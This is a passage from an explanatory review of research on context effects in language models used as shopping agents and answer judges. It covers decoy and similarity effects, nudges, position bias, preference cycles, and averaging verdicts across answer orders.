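| People | +4.0 | Not tested | +9.9 | Not tested |

Only the position columns measure a context effect in the strict sense. The smallest model, GPT-4.1 Nano, almost always bought the first product it saw, while most of the others tended to choose the second when the ratings were equal. The nudges add information, true or false, and one of them ("Buy 1 Get 1 Free") is a real discount. Cherep and colleagues also count strong responses to price and ratings as biases, but most users would want their agent to buy the cheaper of two equally rated products.

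Part of the gap between models and people may come from the models' more consistent choices. Cherep and colleagues ran most models at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model produce its most likely output more often. Compared with a temperature of 1, this multiplies the log-odds between two possible next words by ten, so log-odds of 0.3 (a 57% chance of the favored word) become 3 (95%). The agents wrote out their reasoning before acting, so the effect on their final choices is harder to calculate. Temperature can't explain the whole gap, because OpenAI's reasoning models ran at a temperature of 1, and GPT-5 still followed the nudges when rating and price were equal.

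*AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) adapted a decision task designed for people. The agents again responded to nudges much more strongly than people did, according to PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*.

Percentages also can't exceed 100%, so they can hide differences between strong cues. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) therefore measured influence in money. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sentence to one and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six kinds of sentence each led the model to choose the product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price increase needed to bring that down to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. They tested the full set of sentences only on GPT-4o, an older model.

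One of their tests measures a framing effect in the strict sense. One product's description said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, while the other's said that 1 out of 10 returns it. The positive wording was worth one of the largest premiums in the experiment. At equal prices, however, it won less often than a claim that only a few items were left, so counting only wins would have wrongly ranked that claim above it.

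Buecheler and colleagues also warn that a bias towards the first option can look like indifference. A model that always picks the first product will pick each product exactly 50% of the time when researchers balance the order. This happened in the recruiter experiment, where some of GPT-4's even splits between target and rival were averages of lopsided choices in each order.

### Models released in 2026

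Agents built on newer models are still easy to steer. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,600 agents that bought groceries through a web browser, choosing between two products in each of six categories. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The shop had already selected one product in each pair for some agents, and for others it marked one product as having the highest customer satisfaction.

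Without any influence, agents would pick the favoured product half the time. They kept the preselected product 92% of the time with reasoning switched off and 86% with high reasoning. They chose the product with the satisfaction label 96% of the time with reasoning off and 98% with high reasoning. Reasoning therefore weakened the effect of preselection and slightly strengthened that of the label, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that neither scale nor reasoning reliably makes models less sensitive to context. Following the label is sensible when two packets of pasta are otherwise alike, because it gives information about the product that preselection does not.

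Neither condition adds a decoy. Halimeh and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by their coauthor Kevin Bösch as evidence that decoys influence the product choices of agents that use screens. But no published study appears to have given the classic three-option task to a general-purpose model released in 2026, so it is unclear whether current frontier models respond to decoys as GPT-4 did.

The closest recent evidence comes from the October 2026 tests of Jev, the model that returns probabilities instead of text. Rajput and colleagues found that adding a label similar to the wrong answer lowered the wrong answer's probability and shifted the log-odds towards the correct label by 0.10. This is a similarity effect, the opposite of an attraction effect. However, the added labels were not strict decoys, because they were not worse than another label on a set of attributes.

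### The problem of memorised experiments

Language models learn from text that includes decades of research on choice, so a model may reproduce a famous result because its training text described that result. Peng and colleagues found a possible case in a study of defaults, the options that apply unless a person changes them. They asked 600 people and their digital twins about organ donation, using the exact wording of a well-known 2003 study, and about choosing a green energy supplier, using an older scenario with new company names.

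The twins showed a large default effect for organ donation, with a coefficient of 0.92, while the effect in people was 0.09 and not significant. When donation was the default, 88% of the twins stayed donors, compared with 61% of the people. In this famous task, the twins' answers were closer to the published result than to the answers of the people they were supposed to imitate. For green energy, people showed a clear effect of 0.50, while the twins' effect was 0.14 and not significant.

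Peng and colleagues suspect that the organ donation study is better represented in the training data. That is plausible, but the two tasks also differ in other ways, and changing the company names does little to hide the original question. A cleaner test would give models the same question both as published and thoroughly rewritten.

Simple recall is less likely to explain the recruiter results, because a model is very unlikely to have read the right response for each of the dozens of decoy positions on Valkanova and Yordanov's grids. It could still have learned the general rule from marketing textbooks and recognised the format, since decoy experiments typically offer two well-matched options and an obviously inferior third. But recognising the experiment would not explain why a model follows the bias when the prompt tells it to be fair, or why a detailed warning had so little effect.

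Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues generated new test material for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) to reduce the risk that models would recall published experiments. They wrote a pair of templates for each of 30 biases, identical except for the part that should trigger the bias. GPT-4o then filled in the details for 200 management scenarios, such as a marketing manager setting a budget. In 30,000 tests on 20 models, every bias appeared in at least some models. The new wording prevents a model from recalling an exact passage, but the templates keep the structure of the published experiments, so a model may still recognise the type of test.

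### From choosing a candidate to judging an answer

Even a decoy effect that does not come from memory may not carry over to AI judges. The recruiter and shopping tasks describe options with numbers, and the effect may disappear when the options are pieces of prose, as it did in Frederick and colleagues' experiment for people who saw only verbal descriptions.

The recruiter's two main candidates were also designed to be equally qualified, with nine years of experience each, so the employer lost nothing when the decoy changed the choice. The answers an AI judge compares often differ in quality. A decoy effect of the same size might not change the winner then, and it would matter most when the answers are close in quality.

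Developers can also tell a judge what to value, whereas a shopper or recruiter has to settle a trade-off that the task leaves open. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user did not trust expert recommendations, the recommendations had almost no effect, and when they said that the user highly valued them, the agents followed them nearly every time. Clear criteria may therefore reduce context effects, but they do not always prevent them. The recruiters were told that both qualifications counted equally, and the decoys still influenced their choices.

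These experiments show that a language model can show an attraction effect, and that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so consistently with numerical options. Testing whether a model does the same when it evaluates text requires a different task. Liu and He (2024) came closer to this in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, where people and language models assessed the credibility of medical information. They also found a decoy effect, which was more widespread in the models' judgments than in people's.

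## Experiments that change which other answers the judge sees

Developers often ask a judge to compare near-copies unintentionally. They test a new version of a model against the old one, or collect several drafts from a single model, and the answers have similar wording, layout and mistakes. If judges treat such answers as travellers treat the red and blue buses, the near-copies will take picks mainly from each other rather than from a third, different answer.

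### Near-copies in human votes

Bakshi and colleagues first looked for the similarity effect in human votes from Chatbot Arena. Voters there compare only two answers, but the theories that predict the effect among three or more answers also apply to pairs. When two answers share most of their strengths and weaknesses, the choice depends on the few details that differ, so the better answer should win more often than its overall score implies. When the answers are less alike, the same advantage should matter less because the choice also depends on the voter's taste.

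The test adds one number, k, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log [ P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) ] = k × (score of A − score of B)

For unrelated models, k is 1 by definition. In 1.14 million decisive votes from 2023 and 2024, k was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted 55% to 57% and a predicted 70% to 76%. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, k was 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17 for the same three groups.

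Launch dates do not explain the pattern, because unrelated models that joined the site within two weeks of each other had a k of 0.99. Ties matter more, since including all of them in the statistical model lowers k for versions from 1.37 to 1.21. Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions and 35% of those between unrelated models. Similar wording predicted a high k better than similar meaning did. The votes can't show whether each voter compares details or whether voters disagree about qualities that related models share.

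Two samples from one model are the closest near-copies, and reward models often have to tell such pairs apart. In older human comparisons of such summaries, k was 1.17 overall but only 1.02 in the part of the data meant for training. Bakshi and colleagues call that test inconclusive.

### A third answer from a sibling model

The experiment varied which answers AI judges saw together. Eight inexpensive models, including four sibling pairs such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, answered 200 Arena prompts. Each of four judges (DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) read a prompt with two or three anonymous answers and gave the letter of the best one, for a total of 138,400 judgments.

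Call the siblings' answers S1 and S2, and an outside model's answer T. The judges chose from a menu of S1, S2 and T, and from another menu on which an unrelated answer, U, replaced S2. The similarity effect is the difference between the two menus in the log-odds of T over S1:

δ = log [ P(T) / P(S1) ] with S2 present − log [ P(T) / P(S1) ] with U present

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires δ to be zero. In an invented example, a judge makes 600 choices from each menu, seeing each of 200 prompts with the answers in three different orders. With U present, it picks each answer 200 times, so the log-odds of T over S1 are log(200/200) = 0. With S2 present, it picks T 212 times, S1 192 times and S2 196 times. The log-odds rise to log(212/192) = 0.10, so δ is 0.10. If S2 were a perfect substitute for S1, S1 and S2 would get 150 choices each and T would get 300, so δ would be log(300/150)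 = 0.69.

U serves as a placebo. It keeps the number of answers at three, so the two menus differ only in whether the third answer is a near-copy. U must also be about as good as S2, or δ can differ from zero even for a judge with no similarity effect. For example, suppose a judge picks a slot at random 30% of the time and otherwise follows Luce's formula exactly, with strengths of 2 for T and 1 for each sibling. When the third answer is S2, the judge picks T 45% of the time and S1 27.5%, a log-odds of 0.49. When it is a U of strength 3, the judge picks T 33.3% of the time and S1 21.7%, a log-odds of 0.43, so δ is 0.06. Bakshi and colleagues therefore used scores from two of the judges to choose a U that matched S2 in strength before they ran the other two judges.

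Compared with this matched placebo, δ averaged +0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), the figure mentioned in the first section. It was positive for every judge, and the average was the same for the two judges not used to choose the placebo. The effect is about a seventh of what perfect substitution would produce.

Those figures pool the choices over all prompts, and pooling alone can create a similarity effect, as the two-prompt example in the first section showed. Siblings tend to do well on the same prompts. The correlation between their win shares across prompts was 0.35 for versions, compared with 0.09 for unrelated models. S2 therefore wins most of its votes on prompts where S1 would also have won, and few on prompts where T is strong. In the totals, S1 loses more votes than T does, even if adding S2 doesn't change the odds between S1 and T on any prompt.

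The average shift within prompts was +0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to +0.09. Only GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 still showed a clear effect; Gemini's −0.04 and Claude Haiku's −0.10 were indistinguishable from zero. The within-prompt average is the relevant figure for AI feedback because preference labels compare answers to the same prompt, but it is imprecise because each judge saw each menu only three times per prompt. Most likely, some judges have a small similarity effect and others have none.

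Human ratings are no clearer. In the PRISM dataset, 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen, and Bakshi and colleagues treated the top-rated answer as the person's choice. The presence of another version of the same model shifted the log-odds by +0.17 (interval −0.06 to +0.39). Another size of the same model made no visible difference. Only Claude 2.0 and 2.1 showed a clear shift, of +0.40. The data are too imprecise to tell whether people respond to near-copies more strongly than AI judges do.

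### Adding a label to a list

Short labels are easier to control than whole answers. Rajput and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, then made 299,463 calls to Jev. They added a label that was similar to the correct label (A), similar to its strongest rival (B), random, from another field, or a paraphrase of B. The main analysis used 647 texts for which A and B each had at least 5% of the probability.

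Noise makes any measured shift look larger than it is. To correct for this, Rajput and colleagues ran every menu twice and subtracted the variation between identical calls from the squared shift. On the two sets of customer questions, the typical size of the remaining shift in the log-odds of A over B ranged from 0.20 to 0.52, depending on the added label, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 for noise alone.

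A label similar to B shifted the log-odds towards A by 0.10 when it came last in the list and by 0.18 when it came first. Under the registered rule, this result rejects an attraction effect in favour of a similarity effect.

The other half of the similarity prediction failed. A label similar to A should have shifted the odds away from A, but it made no measurable difference when it came last, and it shifted the odds by 0.10 *towards* A when it came first. One explanation is that any related label pushes Jev towards the correct answer, and similarity has a weaker, additional effect. If the two effects add up and similarity works equally on both sides, the similarity effect is only about 0.04.

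The paraphrase is a sharper test because Luce's formula and Tversky's elimination by aspects make different predictions for exact copies, as they do for the red and blue buses. The table shows the averages for 547 texts on which A started with 65.6%.

| After adding a paraphrase of B | Luce's formula | Elimination by aspects | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | About 49% | 65.6% | 64.0% |
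| Change in log-odds of A over B | 0 | +0.69 | +0.37 |
| Change in log-odds of A over B and its paraphrase together | −0.69 | 0 | −0.11 |

The paraphrase took almost no probability from A, as Tversky's model predicts. But it received only 12.4% while the original wording kept 23.6%, so Jev did not treat the two wordings as equivalent. The similarity effect is much stronger here than for sibling models, which makes sense because a paraphrased label means the same thing as the original, while sibling models write different answers.

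Most users would want the rival's share to stay the same when a paraphrase is added. A shift of 0.2 caused by a news topic unrelated to the customer's question is harder to defend. Long lists make such shifts worse. With 255 labels, mostly from unrelated fields, the typical shift reached 1.0 and accuracy fell from 85% to 81%.

Rajput and colleagues ran the same test on two small models. Kev-4B scores each label separately, and its odds barely shifted, but adding a paraphrase of the wrong label lowered the correct label's probability almost as much as Luce's formula predicts. Qwen3.5-4B-Base read the whole list in an ordinary prompt, and its odds shifted by 0.7 to 1.1. Its set-up is closer to an AI judge's than Jev's is, but it chose correctly between A and B only 55% of the time on these difficult texts, so its odds may have been easy to move.

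Asking Jev a separate yes/no question about each label reduced the shifts to below 0.02. It also lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, and by almost 16 points with 128 labels. Seeing the alternatives probably helps the model notice which distinction matters, and asking separate questions removes that help along with the distortion.

### Replacing the third answer

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) changed one of the answers being compared by judges that read full answers. Two Llama 3 judges ranked answers A, B and C from UltraFeedback, a public collection with several answers to each prompt, then ranked A, B and D. The table shows how often the order of A and B reversed.

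| Judge | Changed answer comes last | Changed answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

Tripathi and colleagues don't report how often the ranking of A and B reverses when the set of answers stays the same. Other studies suggest that this rate could be anywhere from zero to larger than the whole effect. The small judges that Shaik and colleagues tested changed no verdicts when shown a pair again in the same order, and Jev's top choice changed in about 1% of identical calls. The OpenAI models in Yagubyan's study disagreed with their own majority verdict 13.6% of the time, although that figure includes the effect of shuffling the answers.

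The gap between the two columns is harder to attribute to noise, which should be similar wherever the third answer is placed. The gap suggests that an answer influences the comparison more when the judge reads it first. Jev's similar labels also had larger effects at the top of the list. Alternatively, the judges may be less certain about answers in second and third place. It is unclear whether the reversals follow a similarity pattern, because Tripathi and colleagues did not record which of the first two answers C and D resembled.

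In an earlier experiment, *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) asked five models to rank the four options in exam questions, then removed one option and asked again. On a scale where 100 means that the remaining options kept their order, GPT-4o scored about 80 when the removed option was wrong and 66 when it was correct. Exam options are a poor substitute for the answers a judge usually compares, though, because there may be no sensible order for the three wrong options left after the correct one is removed.

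### Judging one answer or two

A judge that sees one answer at a time can't show a menu effect. Tripathi and colleagues tested whether style also influences such a judge less than one that compares answers. They had four open-weight judges from the Llama and Qwen families compare pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. A language model then rewrote each losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions to keep the content the same.

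In pairwise comparison, losing answers rewritten in a new style won 35% of the time. When the same judges scored each answer separately, their preference flipped in only 9% of cases. The new style is not a context effect, because it changes the answer itself, but it had much more influence when the judge saw both answers together. The study has no control in which the losing answers were reworded without a new style, so rewording alone may have caused some of the flips.

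Separate scores may also look stable because they miss differences between answers. In a second experiment, with pairs of equally good answers, separate scores tied 85 to 93% of the time, while pairwise judges declared a tie only 2 to 7% of the time. A tie was correct because both answers followed all the formatting instructions the judges had to check, but a judge that gives most answers the same score would also pass this test.

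Tripathi and colleagues therefore also made one of the answers worse by having it ignore one, two or all three formatting instructions, and then had a model rewrite it to sound assertive. The pairwise judges picked the better answer much less often, especially when the worse one ignored only one or two instructions. The accuracy of the separate scores hardly changed, so bluntness can't be the whole explanation.

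This seems to conflict with the result for Jev, which lost accuracy when it considered each label separately, but the tasks differ. The best label for a customer's question depends on which labels are available, whereas a judge can check whether an answer uses three paragraphs without seeing any other answer. Single-answer scoring is probably better for checks against a fixed standard, and comparison is probably better for small differences in overall quality.

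### Preferences that go in circles

A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has *non-transitive* preferences. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce these three verdicts, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. Noise and position effects can produce such cycles. A judge can also produce them by weighing different qualities depending on which two answers it sees, which would be a context effect spread over several calls.

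In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers model A's answer to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's on the same prompt. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, they found cycles on 4.0% of prompts when the three models differed clearly in ability and 8.5% when all three were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 20.9% and 22.9% whichever models it compared, while deciding each comparison by coin flip would give 25%.

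GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycles came largely from position effects. On more than 96% of prompts, at least one of its three verdicts depended on the order of the answers. GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even on prompts where order made no difference, so position can't be the only cause. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the verdicts depend less on order but increased the number of cycles. Letting the judge declare a tie increased both order dependence and the number of cycles.

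Cycles mostly disappear when results are averaged. Xu and colleagues found none among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts across all prompts and both orders, but they found milder departures from the Bradley–Terry model. GPT-4-Turbo (also one of the models being ranked) was level with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

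Some later judges did worse than GPT-4-Turbo, though on different material. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 when they judged long answers to questions.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several rankings predicted models' choices better than one ranking with noise. In one of its examples, a model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. If such cycles were only noise around one ranking, repeating each comparison often enough would remove them. Moral dilemmas are far from ordinary feedback, but if judges of answers behave in the same way, more repetitions will measure the contradictions more precisely without resolving them.

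### Next to a very bad page

The experiment by Liu and He comes closest to a decoy test with real text. For three questions about COVID-19 treatments, 540 people and nine language models rated the credibility of web pages from 1 to 5. One page, the target, contained misinformation, and another was correct. In the decoy condition, a third page made an obviously false claim on the same subtopic as the target. In the control condition, the third page was a random search result. The table shows the target's average rating without and with the decoy.

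| Rater | Blood pressure drugs | Hydroxychloroquine | Monoclonal antibodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.95 → 3.98 | 3.68 → 3.62 | 3.96 → 4.01 |
| GPT-4o, four searches in one conversation | 3.02 → 3.51 | 2.88 → 3.27 | 3.29 → 3.62 |
| GPT-4o, each search separately | 3.06 → 3.14 | 3.29 → 3.44 | 3.26 → 3.54 |

The decoy had no overall effect on people, but GPT-4o rated the misinformation higher on all three topics when the decoy was present. When GPT-4o handled each search in a separate conversation, only the increase for monoclonal antibodies remained significant. Other models were less consistent. GPT-4o-mini's rating of the target on monoclonal antibodies fell from 4.04 to 3.53 with the decoy present.

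The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the models received every page while people chose which results to open, and many never opened the decoy. Among people who opened the decoy before the target, the target's rating rose from 3.95 to 4.44 for the blood pressure drugs but did not rise significantly for the other two topics. Each model rated the same few sets of pages 45 times, so the significance tests for the models are weak evidence of how they would rate other pages.

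It is also doubtful that this is an attraction effect. Liu and He looked only at whether the target's rating rose, not at whether it rose relative to the correct page's. The decoy also replaced a random page that was often credible, and substituting a worse page might raise the rating of any page shown with it.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, tested this kind of contrast. Four models scored, from 0 to 3, how well passages answered a search query. Each batch began with four or eight passages that human assessors had scored either 0 or 3. The passages that followed, each scored 2 by the assessors, were the same in both conditions.

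The later passages usually scored lower after good ones than after bad ones. For a query about the life cycle of fleas, GPT-4o gave the later passages an average score of 0.88 after four highly relevant passages and 1.74 after four irrelevant ones. In batches of eight passages, its scores differed significantly in this direction for nine of the ten queries. Llama 2 70B was the exception among the models. Its scores showed the same pattern in the shortest batches but a slight reversal in the longest.

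Researchers call this *threshold priming*, on the theory that the first items set the standard for the rest. Scholer and colleagues found the same effect in human assessors in 2013, so the models resemble people in judging prose as well as in choosing between rows of numbers. Threshold priming is a context effect, but it differs from attraction and similarity because the passages do not compete for a single choice. A judge affected by it may still rank the later answers in a batch correctly, but the scores it gives them are not comparable with scores from another batch.

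These models are old, and the size of the effect in current judges is unknown. Chen and colleagues recommend scoring each set several times in random order, which would spread the effect more evenly within a batch. Reordering would not help if one whole batch were better than another.

### Attraction in shoppers, similarity in judges

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured a job candidate when the options included a worse version of that candidate. Judges of text mostly favour an answer less when a similar one is added, if they respond at all. The simplest explanation is that the experimenters added different kinds of option. The recruiter's decoy was clearly worse than the target, so it won few choices and could mainly make the target look better by comparison. A sibling's answer is often about as good as the original, so it takes many choices from it. Jev's added labels were not true decoys either,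 so that test does not rule out attraction.

The form of the options may matter too, as it does for people. A recruiter can see at once that 2 and 5 years of experience are worse than 3 and 6, but a judge of prose has to work out that one answer is worse than another in every respect. The recruiters also ran on much older models than the judges in the sibling test.

One experiment could separate the first explanation from the other two. Researchers would make copies of an answer with progressively more errors, then show judges each copy alongside the original and an equally good rival. If the effect depends on how inferior the added answer is, a lightly damaged copy should hurt the original and a badly damaged one should help it. If judges show no attraction effect in prose, the harm should fade as the copy gets worse but never become a benefit.

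None of the studies described here tests the compromise effect with real answers. Rajput and colleagues list such a test as future work, together with true decoys. Length would be an easy attribute to test first. A judge could choose among a medium answer, a long answer, and a third that is either very short or very long. The medium answer is the middle option when the third is very short, and the long answer is the middle option when the third is very long. A general preference for long answers would not distort the comparison, because the medium and long answers are the same in both sets.

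## Experiments that swap the order of the answers

Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change their wording, so a careful judge should give the same verdict. Adding or replacing an answer does change what the judge reads, so some of the resulting shift may be reasonable. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested three early judges by swapping answers. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice to produce pairs of similar answers, then showed the judges every pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, favoured whichever answer came first in 30%, and favoured whichever came second in 5%. Claude-v1 was consistent for only 24% and favoured whichever came first in 75%.

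Much of Claude-v1's preference for the first answer was a preference for the name "Assistant A", which the prompt gave to that answer's author. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56%, and it then favoured the second answer more often than the first. A swap test that always gives the first answer the same label can't distinguish a preference for the label from a preference for the position.

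### How to read a swap test

A judge's consistency is the share of pairs for which it picks the same answer in both orders. If there are no ties, a judge that changes its verdict has picked the same slot twice. Its *lean* is toward the slot it picks more often in those pairs. The table shows three invented judges, each with 100 pairs.

| Judge | Same answer both times | First slot both times | Second slot both times | First slot's share of all verdicts |
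|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 90 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Guessing | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Leaning | 50 | 45 | 5 | 70% |

The guessing judge and the leaning judge are equally inconsistent, but only the leaning judge is biased. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would produce the guessing row. Its errors favour no position, so they make feedback noisier without systematically rewarding the answer that comes first.

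A judge can also produce the guessing row by reliably favouring the first answer on some questions and the second on others. Repeating each pair in the same order distinguishes this from random guessing, which would change some verdicts even then. Shaik and colleagues' small judges gave stable verdicts on these repeats, so the order must have caused their reversals.

### Judges tested in 2025 and 2026

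Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, had three judges compare the same pairs of news summaries in both orders, with ties allowed. They set the temperature to 0 to limit random variation. The table shows how many verdicts changed between orders, and in how many of those cases the judge picked the same slot both times. The remaining changes had other causes, such as the judge calling a tie in only one of the orders.

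| Judge | Changed verdicts | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Lean towards the second answer, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 1.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 4.70 |

The last column shows each judge's lean toward one position, which the statistical model treats as constant. The lean is how far the log-odds are from even when the two answers are equally good, so swapping the answers shifts the log-odds by twice the lean. Ignoring ties, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would pick the second of two equally good summaries 55% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 76% and Claude Haiku 4.5 99%. DeepSeek's lean is too small to distinguish from zero.

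*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, mostly small or open-weight models. The pairs of answers came from Chatbot Arena and two other collections with human ratings, and every judge compared each pair in both orders. Some judges favored the first answer and others the second, to varying degrees, and those with stronger preferences generally changed more of their verdicts when the order was swapped. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the five least consistent judges on the Arena pairs, so its sensitivity to order extends beyond news summaries.

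Order mattered much less in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026), which used GPT-5.2 as a judge to compare models trained on ratings from different groups of people. The judge ranked five answers to each of 3,000 questions five times, with the answers in a new random order each time. Without a position effect, each position would hold the winner 20% of the time. The actual shares ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%, and the correlation between an answer's position in the list and its final rank was only 0.047.

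This rules out a strong overall lean, but GPT-5.2 still picked different winners from the same answers fairly often. Its rankings agreed on the winner with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the five models won about equally often, two rankings of the same answers had the same winner roughly 77% of the time. GPT-5.2 ran at temperature 0, so the changing order probably explains much of the disagreement. It is closer to the guessing judge in the invented table than to the leaning one, though far more consistent than the guessing judge.

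None of these judges is among the most capable models of late 2026. Lukassen and colleagues found that newer judges rarely change their verdicts, which suggests that the strongest models would do well. But newer judges aren't always better, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is newer than GPT-4o-mini and leans far more toward one position.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

A fixed lean matters most when the answers are close in quality. GPT-4o-mini has a lean of 1.14 towards the second answer. If it would choose answer A 60% of the time without the lean, it chooses A 82% of the time with the lean when A comes second and 32% when A comes first, so the order decides which answer is likely to win. If it would choose A 95% of the time without the lean, it chooses A 98% of the time when A comes second and 86% when A comes first, so A remains the clear favourite in both orders.

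The same judge can therefore look reliable on one set of pairs and unreliable on another. Zheng and colleagues deliberately made their test hard by pairing answers from the same model, some of which even people could not tell apart. Preference data for training often consists of such pairs, so a judge is probably less consistent on that data than on answers from very different models.

Position effects also depend on the format of the judgment. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o rank lists of six or seven answers. Position affected the results most when GPT-4o wrote the ranking directly, and least when it compared every pair of answers in a single response and the researchers used those pairwise verdicts. Both prompts told GPT-4o not to let the order influence its decision.

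The direct ranking was more affected by answer order than the pairwise verdicts, but it was more accurate. On MT-Bench questions, it agreed with human raters on 87% of pairs, compared with 81% for the pairwise verdicts.

Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before a verdict reduces position effects. Wang and colleagues found that severe position effects became more common when judges explained themselves first. Xu and colleagues' results for GPT-4-Turbo suggested the opposite.

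Both results could be right, because reasoning also makes a judge more certain. When GPT-4o compared pairs without writing an explanation, the standard deviation of its verdict averaged 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1. With an explanation it was 0.002, which means GPT-4o put almost all its probability on one answer. If a swap would have moved a judge's probability for one answer from 55% to 45% without reasoning, it might move it from nearly 100% to nearly 0% with reasoning. So reasoning could make reversals rarer but more extreme. Both studies used older models not trained to reason at length, so current reasoning models may behave differently.

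### Comparison with people

The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment favoured the stockings on the far right. If AI judges had all inherited one such human habit, they should favour the same position as each other. GPT-4 favoured the first answer in 2023, while GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 favour the second, and the 21 judges in *DIAL* include both kinds. These differences do not fit a single habit learned from human text, but different models could still have learned different preferences from different sets of human ratings.

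When people compare chatbot answers, they may have little position bias for AI judges to inherit. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Cai and colleagues used, answer A won 2,771 times and answer B 2,659 times, giving A 51.0% of the decisive votes. If A and B stand for the two sides of the screen, and the site assigned models to sides at random, these votes show no detectable preference for either side. Several AI judges clearly favored one position on the same pairs.

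The comparison is incomplete, since each voter saw a pair in only one order. Some voters may favour the left answer and others the right, and the total would still be even. A proper test would show human raters the same pairs in both orders, far enough apart that they don't remember their first verdict.

### Judging both orders

The remedy that takes the least work is to randomize the order of the answers. Over many comparisons, each model then appears first about equally often, so the judge's position bias doesn't favor any one model overall. But the bias still affects each verdict in full, so when two answers are close in quality, the pair may get the wrong label.

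Zheng and colleagues preferred to have the judge compare each pair in both orders, counting a win only if the same answer won twice and a tie if the verdicts disagreed. This prevents an answer from winning because of its position, but it requires a second call and leaves many pairs without a winner. With a judge that favors one position as strongly as Claude Haiku 4.5 did on the news summaries, most pairs would end as ties. A developer who saw only the ties might conclude that the answers were equally good.

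Many of those ties contain usable information. Suppose a judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. The judge picks A in the first order and B in the second, so the tie rule records a tie. But the average of the two probabilities is 65%, which favours A.

Wang and colleagues compared two ways of combining an AI judge's results from both answer orders, using RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners. When Llama 3.1 8B gave a verdict for each order and the researchers then combined the verdicts, its accuracy was 56.7%, with ties counting as half right. When they averaged the probabilities first and then picked the most likely verdict, accuracy rose to 73.1%. GPT-4o, judging without explanations, improved only from 89.3% to 90.3%, presumably because its verdicts rarely depended on the order.

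Picking a winner from the averaged probabilities raised the mean squared error of Llama's labels from 0.240 to 0.265, because it turned weak preferences into confident labels. Keeping the averaged preference as a soft label lowered the error to 0.222, so the soft label is the better choice for training a reward model.

### Averaging log-odds

Averaging probabilities does not fully remove a lean. Let q be the judge's log-odds for A over B without a position effect, and let b be a constant bonus for the answer in first place. With A first, the log-odds are q + b. With B first, they are q − b. The average is

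[(q + b) + (q − b)] / 2 = q

so the bonus cancels exactly, however large it is.

Averaging the probabilities instead of the log-odds still picks the right winner, but it understates the preference. If q is 1 and b is 2, the log-odds in the two orders are 3 and −1, which correspond to probabilities of 95% and 27%. Those probabilities average 61%, whereas the average log-odds of 1 corresponds to 73%.

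It also produces labels that no set of Bradley–Terry scores can match exactly, as Cai and colleagues point out. Suppose A's true score is 1 above B's and B's is 1 above C's, so that A's is 2 above C's. With the same bonus, the averaged probabilities correspond to score differences of 0.45, 0.45 and 1.05, but the first two add up to 0.90, not 1.05. A reward model trained on these labels could fit them only approximately, although the judge's underlying preferences fit the formula perfectly.

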